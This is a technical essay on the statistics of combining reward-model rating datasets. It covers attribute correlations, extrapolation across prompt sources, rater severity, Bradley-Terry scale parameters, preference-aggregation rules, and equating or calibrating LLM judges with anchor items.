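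A developer who multiplies the probability that a response is helpful by the probability that it is safe, to get the probability that it is both, assumes that the two are independent. A rule such as "keep the response if predicted helpfulness is above 0.7 and predicted safety is above 0.9" uses only the averages, but a promise that 95% of the kept responses will satisfy both the crowdworkers and the experts is a claim about the joint distribution.

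Uncertainty estimates depend on the residuals most directly. For two attributes,

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1Y+w_2Z)=w_1^2\sigma_Y^2+w_2^2\sigma_Z^2+2w_1w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z),$$

where everything is conditional on the text. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a reward model to output a mean and a spread for each attribute. They assumed that the attributes were independent and added up the variances to get the total uncertainty. Their reason was that multi-attribute models disentangle the attributes, which is a hope more than a finding. It was also avoidable, because they trained on HelpSteer2, where every response has all five ratings, so they could have estimated the covariances. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* makes a different assumption in its theoretical analysis, which takes the noise in the labels to be positively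 correlated between heads.

The assumed correlation between the heads' errors matters more as the number of heads grows. If 19 heads have equally large, independent errors, the error of their average is 23% as large as the error of one head. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the error of the average is 58% as large. A developer who wrongly assumed independence in the second case would report error bars 2.5 times too narrow.

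### What a model that samples whole vectors can have learned

*Diffusion Reward Models* scores a response by generating 32 possible reward vectors, each containing all 19 attribute scores. This doesn't fill the gap, because only 30 of the 171 attribute pairs have joint ratings. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback each rate five attributes on the same responses, which gives ten pairs per dataset. The other 141 pairs combine attributes from different datasets.

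When the network trains on a HelpSteer response, the entries for GPT-4's attributes contain only random noise, because zeros replace the missing ratings. This noise is independent across entries, so it doesn't help predict HelpSteer's scores, and a well-trained network will learn to ignore those entries. If the network still ignores the other sources' entries under the full mask that Wang and colleagues use for scoring, its HelpSteer and GPT-4 scores will vary independently for a given text, which is the conditional independence assumption. If it doesn't, any correlation between those scores comes from how the network happens to generalize.

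Fosdick and colleagues got the second outcome with a different kind of flexible model. When they fused two files without any joint records, their model produced somewhat stronger correlations than conditional independence would imply. They traced this to the model's starting assumptions, since the data contained no joint information about the variables.

The way the vectors are generated also makes their correlations hard to interpret, even for attributes from the same source. At each step, the program predicts the noise with and without the text and multiplies the difference by 7, so the 32 vectors come from a deliberately exaggerated version of the learned distribution. A multiplier of 1 would leave the learned distribution unchanged, but it lowers the model's RewardBench v2 score from 65.6 to 57.6.

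Wang and colleagues compared the model's spread of scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the average distance between the model's distribution and the annotators' was 0.80 rating points, against 1.03 for a baseline that gives every response the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, it was 0.85 against 1.02. This is decent evidence that the model captures disagreement about each attribute. But they tested each attribute separately, so this is not evidence about the joint distribution, even for helpfulness and correctness, which the same annotators had rated together.

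Benchmark scores aren't enough to establish how attributes relate either. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a commercial model that predicts survey answers. Letting Jev use its own earlier answers reduced its overall error on combinations of three answers from 15.3% to 13.5%. Yet Jev estimated that 16.1% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, when the true share was 28.0%.

### Prompts that a source never covered

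So far, both samples came from the same pool of responses. Statistical matching generally relies on this. *Statistical matching using fractional imputation*, published by Statistics Canada, describes the task as combining data sources "from the same target population". The datasets used to train a reward model mostly don't meet that condition, because many cover only one kind of prompt.

In the worked example, suppose that crowdworkers had rated only benign prompts and found 90% of responses helpful, while experts had rated only risky prompts and found 40% safe. A developer who overlooked the difference in prompts would conclude that between 30% and 40% of responses are both helpful and safe. That range looks precise, but it doesn't overlap with the correct range of 45% to 60%, found when both groups rated both kinds of prompt. Without assumptions about the prompts each group skipped, the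 developer could conclude only that the share is between 0% and 65%.

For a reward model, this means that the averages are in doubt. ArmoRM's safety head, for example, extrapolates from BeaverTails when it scores a coding answer. BeaverTails' raters were not asked about a script that leaves a customer database open to attack, and they might have rated it very differently.

Developers routinely use the heads this way. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used a small Llama model to write responses to HelpSteer2 prompts and ArmoRM to score them on attributes such as honesty, verbosity and safety. Those scores determined which response the training treated as better. The evaluation also used ArmoRM's heads, so if the safety head is unreliable on such prompts, the same error would have affected both training and evaluation.

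*Diffusion Reward Models* averages all 19 scores for every text, including five for code attributes, so about a quarter of a poem's reward comes from scores such as code readability.

Covering more attributes seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained one version on UltraFeedback alone, with 240,000 examples and five attributes, which scored 54.6 on RewardBench v2. Another version, trained on half of the merged corpus, with 284,000 examples and all 19 attributes, scored 63.9. They credit the richer set of attributes for the gain. But the merged corpus also added new kinds of prompt, including the safety and mathematics prompts that RewardBench v2 tests, and these alone could explain much of the improvement.

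A developer can get some warning of extrapolation. For a linear head, standard regression theory gives the variance of a prediction for a new response as

$$\sigma^2\, f^{\top}(F^{\top}F)^{-1}f,$$

where $F$ has one row of features for each training example and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residuals. The value is large when the new response differs from the training examples in ways that those examples barely varied among themselves. Lou and colleagues take another route, training three copies of their model with different random seeds and treating strong disagreement as a sign that the models lack the relevant knowledge. Both methods can miss cases where the text looks familiar but the raters would have applied a different standard, because nothing in the training data would make the copies disagree.

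### Which extra ratings would help

To estimate how the residuals covary, a developer needs some responses rated on both attributes. Fosdick and colleagues call such data *glue*. For each of these responses, the developer subtracts each head's prediction from the corresponding rating and multiplies the two residuals, then averages the products across responses.

In Rässler's simulation, adding only 250 complete records to the 5,000 incomplete ones corrected the estimates. Where the true correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, matching had given 0.58 and 0.46, and the corrected estimates averaged 0.80 and 0.11. Fifty complete records also gave roughly the right averages, but in one setting the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 79% of the time. Real ratings will probably need more complete records, because the simulated variables followed a normal distribution and the complete records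 came from the same population as the incomplete ones. In the worked example, the overlap is uncertain only for the risky prompts, and between 160 and 320 jointly rated responses would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points.

Which responses get joint ratings matters as much as how many do. HarperCollins collected its joint answers through short polls on popular websites, which anyone could answer. Fosdick and colleagues therefore didn't trust the polls to represent the population, and used them only to estimate how one set of answers varied given the others. A developer who requested joint ratings only for responses that looked helpful but dangerous would also have an unrepresentative sample, which would make helpfulness and safety seem more opposed than they are.

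Rässler recommends split questionnaires, in which each respondent answers some of the questions and every pair of questions goes to at least some respondents. A developer could likewise have each response rated on only some of the attributes, as long as every pair of attributes is rated together on some responses. Those ratings would be enough to estimate the covariances between attributes, but not the probability that a response passes on all 19.

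Closing the coverage gap requires different data. Rating a sample of coding answers for safety would help the safety head score code, even if nobody rated those answers on anything else. Rating 300 BeaverTails responses on all 19 attributes would show how the attributes relate on BeaverTails prompts, but it wouldn't make the safety head better at scoring code.

One set of responses can serve both purposes if its prompts come from every source and each source's raters rate every response. For ArmoRM, 300 responses would take 5,700 ratings, or 0.3% of the number it trained on. That is too few to retrain a head for every kind of prompt, but enough to find out where ArmoRM's scores go wrong. Getting the original raters back is harder, because HelpSteer's contractors finished in 2023 and OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-4 that rated UltraFeedback with newer models. A new group of raters using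 the old rubric is, strictly speaking, a new source. If several populations also rate the same attribute on these responses, the developer can use the responses as anchor items to compare the populations' scales.

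## Why the same number means different things in different sources

A 0.75 from crowdworkers and a 0.75 from experts can mean different things, even after a developer has rescaled every source to run from 0 to 1. The two groups may differ in how strict they are, how much of the scale they use and how consistently they judge. The developer may also have trained the reward model's two heads, one for each group, with different loss functions.

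### Severity and range use

*Severity* is a rater's systematic tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same items. *Range use* is how far apart a rater's scores are for a given difference in quality: some people hand out 0s and 4s freely, while others rarely leave the middle of the scale. A simple model of a rating from source $s$ has a term for each:

$$r = a_s + b_s\,q + e.$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response, $a_s$ is low if the raters are severe, $b_s$ is high if they spread their ratings widely, and $e$ is random error. If the scale runs from $L$ to $U$, rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives

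$$\frac{r-L}{U-L} = \frac{a_s-L}{U-L} + \frac{b_s}{U-L}\,q + \frac{e}{U-L}.$$

The conversion uses only the printed ends of the scale, so it doesn't remove differences in $a_s$ or $b_s$ between sources that share a scale. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, crowdworkers give a weak response 1 and a strong one 3, while experts give the same two responses 0 and 4. After rescaling, the crowdworkers' scores are 0.25 and 0.75 and the experts' are 0 and 1, so the gap between the experts' scores is still twice as large.

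If all of a source's raters are equally severe, a weighted sum still ranks responses the same way, because the head's scores are all too low by the same amount. Severity does matter if the developer uses a cut-off, such as discarding everything below 0.7, or if severity varies within a source. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so a response that went to a strict annotator got a lower rating. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated both responses to a prompt, so an annotator's severity cancels out of the difference between their ratings.

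How much of the scale annotators use affects the ranking of responses, because it acts as a weight when scores are combined. HelpSteer2 reports a standard deviation of 1.27 points for helpfulness but only 0.65 for coherence, which averaged 3.64 out of 4. Adding the two with equal weights therefore makes a difference of one standard deviation in helpfulness count about twice as much as one in coherence.

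It is hard to tell from the ratings whether that is a distortion. The annotators may have been reluctant to mark down coherence, or the responses may have been almost equally coherent, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret the ratings. Averages from different sources are hard to compare for the same reason. The average verbosity rating rose from 1.53 in HelpSteer to 2.00 in HelpSteer2, but the responses were also three times as long, so the increase is not evidence that the second group of annotators was quicker to call a response verbose.

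### The noise of choices

Choices between responses also have a scale problem, even though an annotator who only picks the better response can't be severe or stick to the middle of the scale.

Suppose responses A and B have values $v_A$ and $v_B$ on some attribute, and an annotator prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(v_A - v_B)\big).$$

The factor $\beta$ is the *scale parameter*. At $\beta = 0$ the annotator picks at random, and the higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably the annotator picks the better response. A Bradley-Terry head has no $\beta$ in its formula. It fits the same probability with $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, so with enough data it learns

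$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(v_A - v_B).$$

Only the product is identified. One can double every difference in value and halve $\beta$ without changing a single predicted choice.

| Annotators | $\beta$ | True difference | How often they pick the better response | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.5 |

More labels would pin down the 62% more precisely, but that figure could equally come from experts who saw a true difference of 0.25.

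Now suppose that the experts judged safety and the crowdworkers judged helpfulness, and that the developer adds the two heads with equal weights. A response that is worse by 1 in safety loses 2 points, and it has to be better by 4 in helpfulness to make up for that. The experts' attribute counts four times as heavily, though nobody decided that it should. (This assumes that a unit of safety is worth as much as a unit of helpfulness.)

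Rescaling the endpoints doesn't help here because the labels are already 0s and 1s. The developer could rescale each head's rewards to run from 0 to 1 across the sample, but that assumes the gap between the best and worst responses in the sample matters equally for both attributes.

Scale parameters can differ a lot between people. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The true differences were known because the experimenters had set the angles. Individual scale parameters ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Judging text is a different task, but a sixfold range on a task this simple makes it unlikely that annotators of long responses all have similar scale parameters.

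The scale parameter can also depend on the attribute. Annotators can spot a rude sentence more easily than a wrong date, so they may split nearly evenly over a serious factual error. A Bradley-Terry head treats this split as a small difference in quality. Xing shows that choices alone don't reveal whether a comparison is hard because the responses are close or because the difference is hidden. Response times might help. In the experiment with the bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when there was no difference and 1.4 seconds when it was largest, while a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference.

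### How choice modellers estimate relative scale

Transport researchers met this problem decades earlier, when they wanted to combine surveys about hypothetical journeys with records of real ones. People choose more consistently in a questionnaire than on a real journey, so the two kinds of data had different scale parameters. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published a way to estimate the ratio between them. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere made the general point for marketing research that coefficients estimated from two sets of choices can differ simply because one group chose more consistently. An analyst therefore has to allow for different scales before concluding that tastes differ.

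Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, give each source its own formula for the value of an option but assume that some coefficients, such as those for fare and travel time, are the same in both. Suppose the coefficients are −0.4 per euro and −0.08 per minute in a model fitted to the survey alone, and −0.2 and −0.04 in a model fitted to real journeys. If travellers care as much about money and time in the survey as they do on real journeys, the survey's scale parameter must be twice as high. The method calls for at least two shared coefficients so that the second provides a check. If the ratio were 2 for money but 5 for time, a difference in scale alone could not explain both.

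Bradley and Daly also used the method within single surveys. In one, 234 Dutch travellers chose repeatedly between pairs of train services, and by the twelfth choice their scale parameter had fallen to about 36% of its value at the second. Bradley and Daly attribute the drop to fatigue, and an annotator rating a long batch of responses may well tire in the same way.

In another survey, some 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service, and were much less consistent about the lower ranks. Using one scale for all ranks ignored this and distorted the results, making having to change buses seem about as important as a 20% difference in travel time. With a separate scale for each rank, changing buses was 2.3 times as important as that difference.

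The method requires the sources to share at least one coefficient, so that their estimates of it can be compared. If experts judged only safety and crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, there is no such coefficient. A learned gap of 2 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness could then mean that the experts were more consistent, that the responses differed more in safety, or both.

When people judge the same attribute of the same responses, their scales can be compared directly. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a scale parameter for each crowdworker along with the rewards. If one worker picks the better of two responses 88% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time, the first worker's scale parameter is about four times as high, however much the two responses differ in true reward. The overall unit is still arbitrary, so Shejole and colleagues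 fix it by convention, giving the rewards an average of 0 and a root mean square of 1. Normalizing two heads this way doesn't give them a common unit.

### Assuming the wrong scale parameter

Standard reward-model training in effect sets $\beta$ to 1 for everyone. Xing points out that if all annotators have the same $\beta$, this only rescales the rewards without changing their ranking. If $\beta$ varies between annotators or there is little data, it can do more harm.

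Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied the second case in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), using simulated robots that had to infer a person's goals from a handful of responses. Overestimating $\beta$ did much more damage than underestimating it. To see why, suppose A is better than B by 1 and a person picks B by mistake. With an assumed $\beta$ of 0.5, this mistake has a probability of 38%, so it hardly counts against the true values. With an assumed $\beta$ of 5, its probability is 0.7%, so the learner will revise its estimate of the person's goals to fit the mistake. It is safer to err on the low side, because if the person never makes mistakes, the true values remain among the best explanations whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes.

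For a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, pooling annotators with different $\beta$ values is the more relevant danger. If experts have a $\beta$ of 2 and crowdworkers have a $\beta$ of 0.5, training one head on both groups' comparisons at $\beta = 1$ gives too much weight to each crowdworker's choice and too little to each expert's.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by asking people to give feedback according to a known reward. They used four such rewards and asked five questions about each. This method is hard to use for chatbots because a developer can easily find pairs of responses where one is known to be better, but not pairs where the size of the difference is known.

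### A separate zero point for every prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the unit or the constant $c(x)$ for each prompt $x$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a short proof. These constants may be small in a trained model, but the loss does not penalize large ones.

They drop out when a developer adds several heads together and compares responses to the same prompt:

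$$\sum_i w_i\big(r_i(x,y) + c_i(x)\big) = \sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,c_i(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it can't change how they rank. But a fixed cut-off, such as rejecting any response with a safety reward below 0, will be stricter on some prompts than on others for no good reason.

The constants also interfere with an obvious way to put two heads on the same scale, which is to divide each by its standard deviation over a large set of prompts and responses. Suppose a head's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and its constants have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. If the two are independent, the overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$. Dividing by it shrinks the differences that matter, those between responses to the same prompt, to 45% of their size. The same head without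 the constants would be divided by 1, so its differences would not shrink.

One remedy is to subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did this for a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal like "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile reward for each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. Subtracting a reference removes $c(x)$, but the rewards are still in units that depend on each group's $\beta$.

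Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts, which would give scores for those prompts a common zero point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that comparing only responses to the same prompt has no inherent advantage. Comparisons across prompts might be odd to make, though, because it isn't obvious whether a good poem is better than a good answer to a tax question.

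### What regression heads keep and lose

A regression head doesn't have these free constants, because the rating scale fixes its zero point and unit. It also copes better with random error. Suppose the experts and crowdworkers had rated responses instead of choosing between them, and that the crowdworkers' errors were large but averaged out to nothing. The average ratings of two responses that differ by 1 point would still differ by 1 point in both groups, so both heads would learn a gap of 1, where the Bradley-Terry heads learned 2 and 0.5. (Close to the ends of the scale this is less true, because a response that deserves a 4 can only be misjudged downwards.)

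Regression heads have a different weakness, which is that they shrink towards the average when they can't tell from the text how raters will score it. If a head has no idea whether a response is a 1 or a 4, the guess that minimizes squared error is somewhere in between. For a well-calibrated head,

$$\mathrm{SD}(\text{predictions}) = \rho \times \mathrm{SD}(\text{ratings}),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness and 0.5 for its coherence. The helpfulness predictions then have a standard deviation of 1.02 and the coherence predictions one of 0.33. Helpfulness ratings varied about twice as much as coherence ratings, but helpfulness predictions vary about three times as much.

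ArmoRM's scores for the list of synonyms for "beautiful" seem to be an example of this, though one response is only weak evidence. On all five HelpSteer attributes, ArmoRM's prediction was closer to the HelpSteer average than to the response's actual rating. For complexity, it predicted 0.38, while the average is 0.39 and the actual rating was 0.50.

Shrinkage helps each head predict its own attribute as accurately as it can, but it also makes an attribute's influence on a sum depend on how easy the attribute is to predict. A very important attribute that is hard to judge from the text, such as whether a medical claim is true, will have scores bunched near the middle and so will rarely decide between two responses.

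Some models contain both a Bradley-Terry head and a regression head. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* shows that reducing the squared error of attribute scores also lowers an upper bound on how often those scores put two responses in the wrong order. This result is a reason to train the heads together, but it doesn't mean that their scores are in the same units. A gap of 1 between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. When the scores come from a regression head, the same gap means one point on the rating scale the annotators used, or the whole scale if the developer has converted it to run from 0 to 1.

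### Two ways to sum up a divided group

The two losses also treat disagreement differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The information is very valuable to the minority who need it. If nobody records which group each annotator belongs to, a model trained on their choices will learn that mentioning the grant makes a response worse, even if the total benefit to the minority far exceeds the annoyance to everyone else.

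Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such pooled choices ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is the share of annotators who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. A head trained by least squares on the annotators' values instead learns the average value. The two rules disagree in a small example from one of the paper's proofs. The Bradley-Terry rewards in the last column are calculated from the example's percentages, with C set to 0.

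| Response | Value to 60% of annotators | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. B beats C by 90% to 10%, so its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks B first, although A has more than twice the average value and a majority prefers A to each of the others.

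The reason is visible in the training loss. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted wins must add up to its observed wins:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j).$$

For A, the left side is 0.46 + 0.74 and the right side is 0.60 + 0.60. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted wins, so a response with more observed wins must end up with a higher reward.

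The same thing can happen when annotators agree about values. In one of Xing's examples, they all value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. They prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so B comes first again.

Borda counts can be a reasonable way to sum up a group. They favour responses that are widely acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate, and they limit the influence of anyone with extreme views. The Borda count and the average value normally rank responses in the same order when annotators' values differ from the average only by independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The average also has its own bias in practice, because people report their values on a rating scale, and those who use the whole scale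 affect the average more than those who stay near the middle.

One drawback of the Borda count is that its ranking depends on which responses happen to be compared. If we add two near-copies of A to the example, and annotators find each no better or worse than A, A's average win rate drops to 55%. But B is now compared with its strongest opponent three times and drops to 52.5%, so A takes first place even though no annotator's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a real risk for chatbots, which tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words.

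How the labels are prepared also matters. Many developers reduce several annotators' choices to a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues note that the model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under this rule, A ranks first, with two wins to B's one.

All these results assume an ideal model that can assign any reward to each response. A linear head on a frozen language model, like each of ArmoRM's, is more constrained. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward fitted to choices can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

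No method trained only on choices can always recover the average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations choosing between A and B. In the first, B is worth 3 more than A to half the people and 1 less to the rest, so B is better on average. In the second, B is worth 1 more than A to half the people and 3 less to the rest, so A is better on average. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so any method that uses only their choices must treat them alike.

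If a developer trains one head on crowdworkers' choices and another on experts' average ratings, the two heads therefore combine their groups' judgments by different rules. In the example with A, B and C, these rules rank A and B in opposite orders, so changing either head's zero point or unit cannot make the heads agree.

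## Putting sources on a common scale

Converting every scale to run from 0 to 1 doesn't account for how raters use each scale. To do better, a developer has to work out which scores from different sources mean the same thing. This requires the sources to have something in common, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether a low average comes from strict raters or bad responses.

Two sources can share *anchor items*, which are responses that both sources rate. If crowdworkers and a language model rate the same hundred responses, any gap between their averages must come from the raters. The US telecommunications agency NTIA (2008) used a common set of video clips to map 13 or 14 viewing experiments onto one scale. Researchers can also add anchors later. *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets* (2026) describes collecting new ratings for images from many existing datasets, then fitting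 a curve for each dataset that converts its old scores to the new scale. A developer who merges old rating datasets faces much the same problem.

Sources can also share raters. If the same annotators rated both datasets and were equally strict each time, any difference between the datasets' average ratings comes from the responses. But annotators' strictness depends on what else they are rating. Pieper and Voran (2024), in *AlignNet*, describe a synthesized voice recording that scored from 1.8 to 4.5 out of 5 across five listening tests, which differed only in the range of other recordings they included. Listeners tend to use the whole scale, so a mediocre recording scores higher when the others are worse.

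The last possibility is a shared outcome, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. If 70% of the answers that crowdworkers score 3 pass, and 70% of those that a language model scores 8 pass, the developer can treat the 3 and the 8 as equivalent. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, used the known answers to benchmark questions to calibrate the combined votes of judges and reward models. One step was Platt scaling, which corrects a probability $p$ with two fitted numbers:

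$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

A shared outcome works for correctness, but there is no test suite for tone.

Most of the evidence on these methods concerns human raters or language-model judges, which are language models prompted to score responses. Much less concerns reward models, and the closest test of a merged model comes from speech research.

### Linear equating

Suppose crowdworkers and a language-model judge rate the same anchor responses for helpfulness. The crowdworkers use a scale from 0 to 4 and average 2.9, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The judge uses a scale from 1 to 10 and averages 7.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

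*Linear equating* matches scores that are equally many standard deviations from their own source's average. A judge's score $x$ becomes

$$y = \mu_C + \frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_J}\,(x-\mu_J),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations of the crowdworkers ($C$) and the judge ($J$). A 6 from the judge is 1.8 below its average, or two standard deviations. Two standard deviations below the crowdworkers' average is $2.9 - 2\times1.2 = 0.5$.

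Endpoint rescaling gives $4\times(6-1)/9 = 2.2$ for the same score. On the crowdworkers' scale, a 2.2 means a slightly below-average response and a 0.5 means one of the worst. The judge rarely gives scores as low as 6, so 0.5 is the better conversion if the aim is to find an equally unusual score.

If the aim is to guess what the crowdworkers would have said, it isn't the better reading. The best straight-line guess is a regression, which multiplies the slope by the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of ratings:

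$$\hat y = \mu_C + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_J}\,(x-\mu_J).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a judge score of 6 predicts a crowdworker rating of 1.7. The judge has misjudged some of the responses it scores 6, and crowdworkers will on average rate those higher.

| Judge's score | Endpoint rescaling | Linear equating | Regression ($\rho=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
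| 10 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

Equating keeps the spread of the crowdworkers' ratings, while regression narrows it to make errors smaller. Much of the evidence below depends on this difference.

A straight-line conversion can also produce scores outside the target scale. In the table, a judge's 10 becomes 5.8, but the crowdworkers' scale stops at 4. *Equipercentile equating* avoids this by matching percentiles, so a score at the judge's 30th percentile becomes the score at the crowdworkers' 30th percentile. It needs more anchors because it estimates the whole distribution, not just its mean and standard deviation.

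Even the straight line is shaky far from the average. If both sets of ratings are roughly normal, the standard error of an equated score $z$ standard deviations from the average, with $n$ anchors, is about

$$\sigma_C\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}\,\big(2+(1+\rho)z^2\big)}.$$

With 100 anchors and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.12 points at the average and 0.24 points for the judge's 6.

All of this assumes that the crowdworkers and the judge are rating the same attribute. If the judge had scored honesty while the crowdworkers scored helpfulness, its 6 would still come out as 0.5, because the formula uses only averages and standard deviations and can't detect the mismatch. A low correlation on the anchors can be a sign of this mismatch, but noisy raters also produce low correlations.

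### An audit of language models that score essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how much anchors can repair. The study, dated August 2026, had 12 language models from four providers score 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were English essays. (One model became unavailable partway through and scored only the Portuguese ones.)

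The models differed in severity by as much as 219 points on the Brazilian essays. Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Yet the correlations between the models' scores and the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have seen almost no difference between these two models.

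Two trained human raters scored each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the score range. The models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of that range. Eleven models will naturally spread out more than two people, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the humans'.

New versions of a model moved too. All five version changes in the study shifted severity by more than chance would explain:

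| Change of version | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A developer who extends an old dataset with scores from a newer version of the same model has therefore probably added a new source. Anchors correct for this well. When Sunkavalli matched the two Sonnet versions on 100 essays, the matching removed the false 133-point drop on average, though any single matching was off by about 7 points. Re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

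Sunkavalli then used human-marked anchor essays to calibrate each model and checked the results on other essays. This part of the study was exploratory, unlike the severity tests, which followed a plan fixed in advance. The last two columns below give results for Nova Lite, one of the most severe models, at a pass mark of 600.

| Calibration on 100 anchors | Typical error, average of all models | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed |
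|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Add a constant | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

Adding a constant produced most of the improvement, and ten anchors were nearly as good as a hundred (an error of 167 points against 160). But an error of 154 points is still large, and even after calibration Nova Lite put about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Anchors can correct a model's average strictness, but they can't make its scores match people's views of which essays are good.

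Equipercentile equating probably did worse on individual essays because it kept the full spread of the human marks. This explanation is simpler than Sunkavalli's, which is overfitting, and it fits the numbers better. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and their average correlation with the models' scores was about 0.515. Regression should then leave an error of $180\sqrt{1-0.515^2}\approx154$, and matching the full spread should leave $180\sqrt{2(1-0.515)}\approx177$. The study's linear and equipercentile methods had almost exactly these errors, so its "linear equating" was probably closer to regression. Equipercentile equating did pass the right number of essays overall, since its wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out, while the other two methods passed 6% too many.

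The human marks came from online essay-correction platforms that recorded one set of marks per essay and nothing about who gave them, so some of the remaining error is in the marks themselves.

A constant correction also assumes that a model is equally strict with good and bad essays. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

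One cheap way to link several datasets would be to have a single language model rate a sample from each, but the audit is a reason for caution. Some models' severity relative to the human marks changed by up to 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. The language, rubric and scale all differed, so the cause is unclear, but a model's severity on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to its severity on another.

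### Isotonic calibration

A straight line is a poor fit when a judge bunches its scores near the top or barely distinguishes a 3 from a 5. *Isotonic calibration* assumes only that a higher score never means a worse response. It looks for the function $f$ that solves

$$\min_f \sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\le f(x') \text{ whenever } x\le x'.$$

$x_i$ is the judge's score for anchor $i$, and $y_i$ is the human rating. Suppose equal numbers of anchors get judge scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the average human ratings for these groups are 1.0, 2.0, 1.6 and 3.0. The dip from 2.0 to 1.6 breaks the rule, so the method pools those two groups and maps both 6 and 7 to 1.8. The method never reverses the judge's order, but it can create ties.

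In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), Lyu and Thompson tried this on ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. Workers experienced in the relevant occupation had rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant a manager would find the response usable without edits. Lyu and Thompson set aside 4,501 of the 45,796 ratings for testing and compared them with scores from 33 judge set-ups, which combined several language models with different prompts and training.

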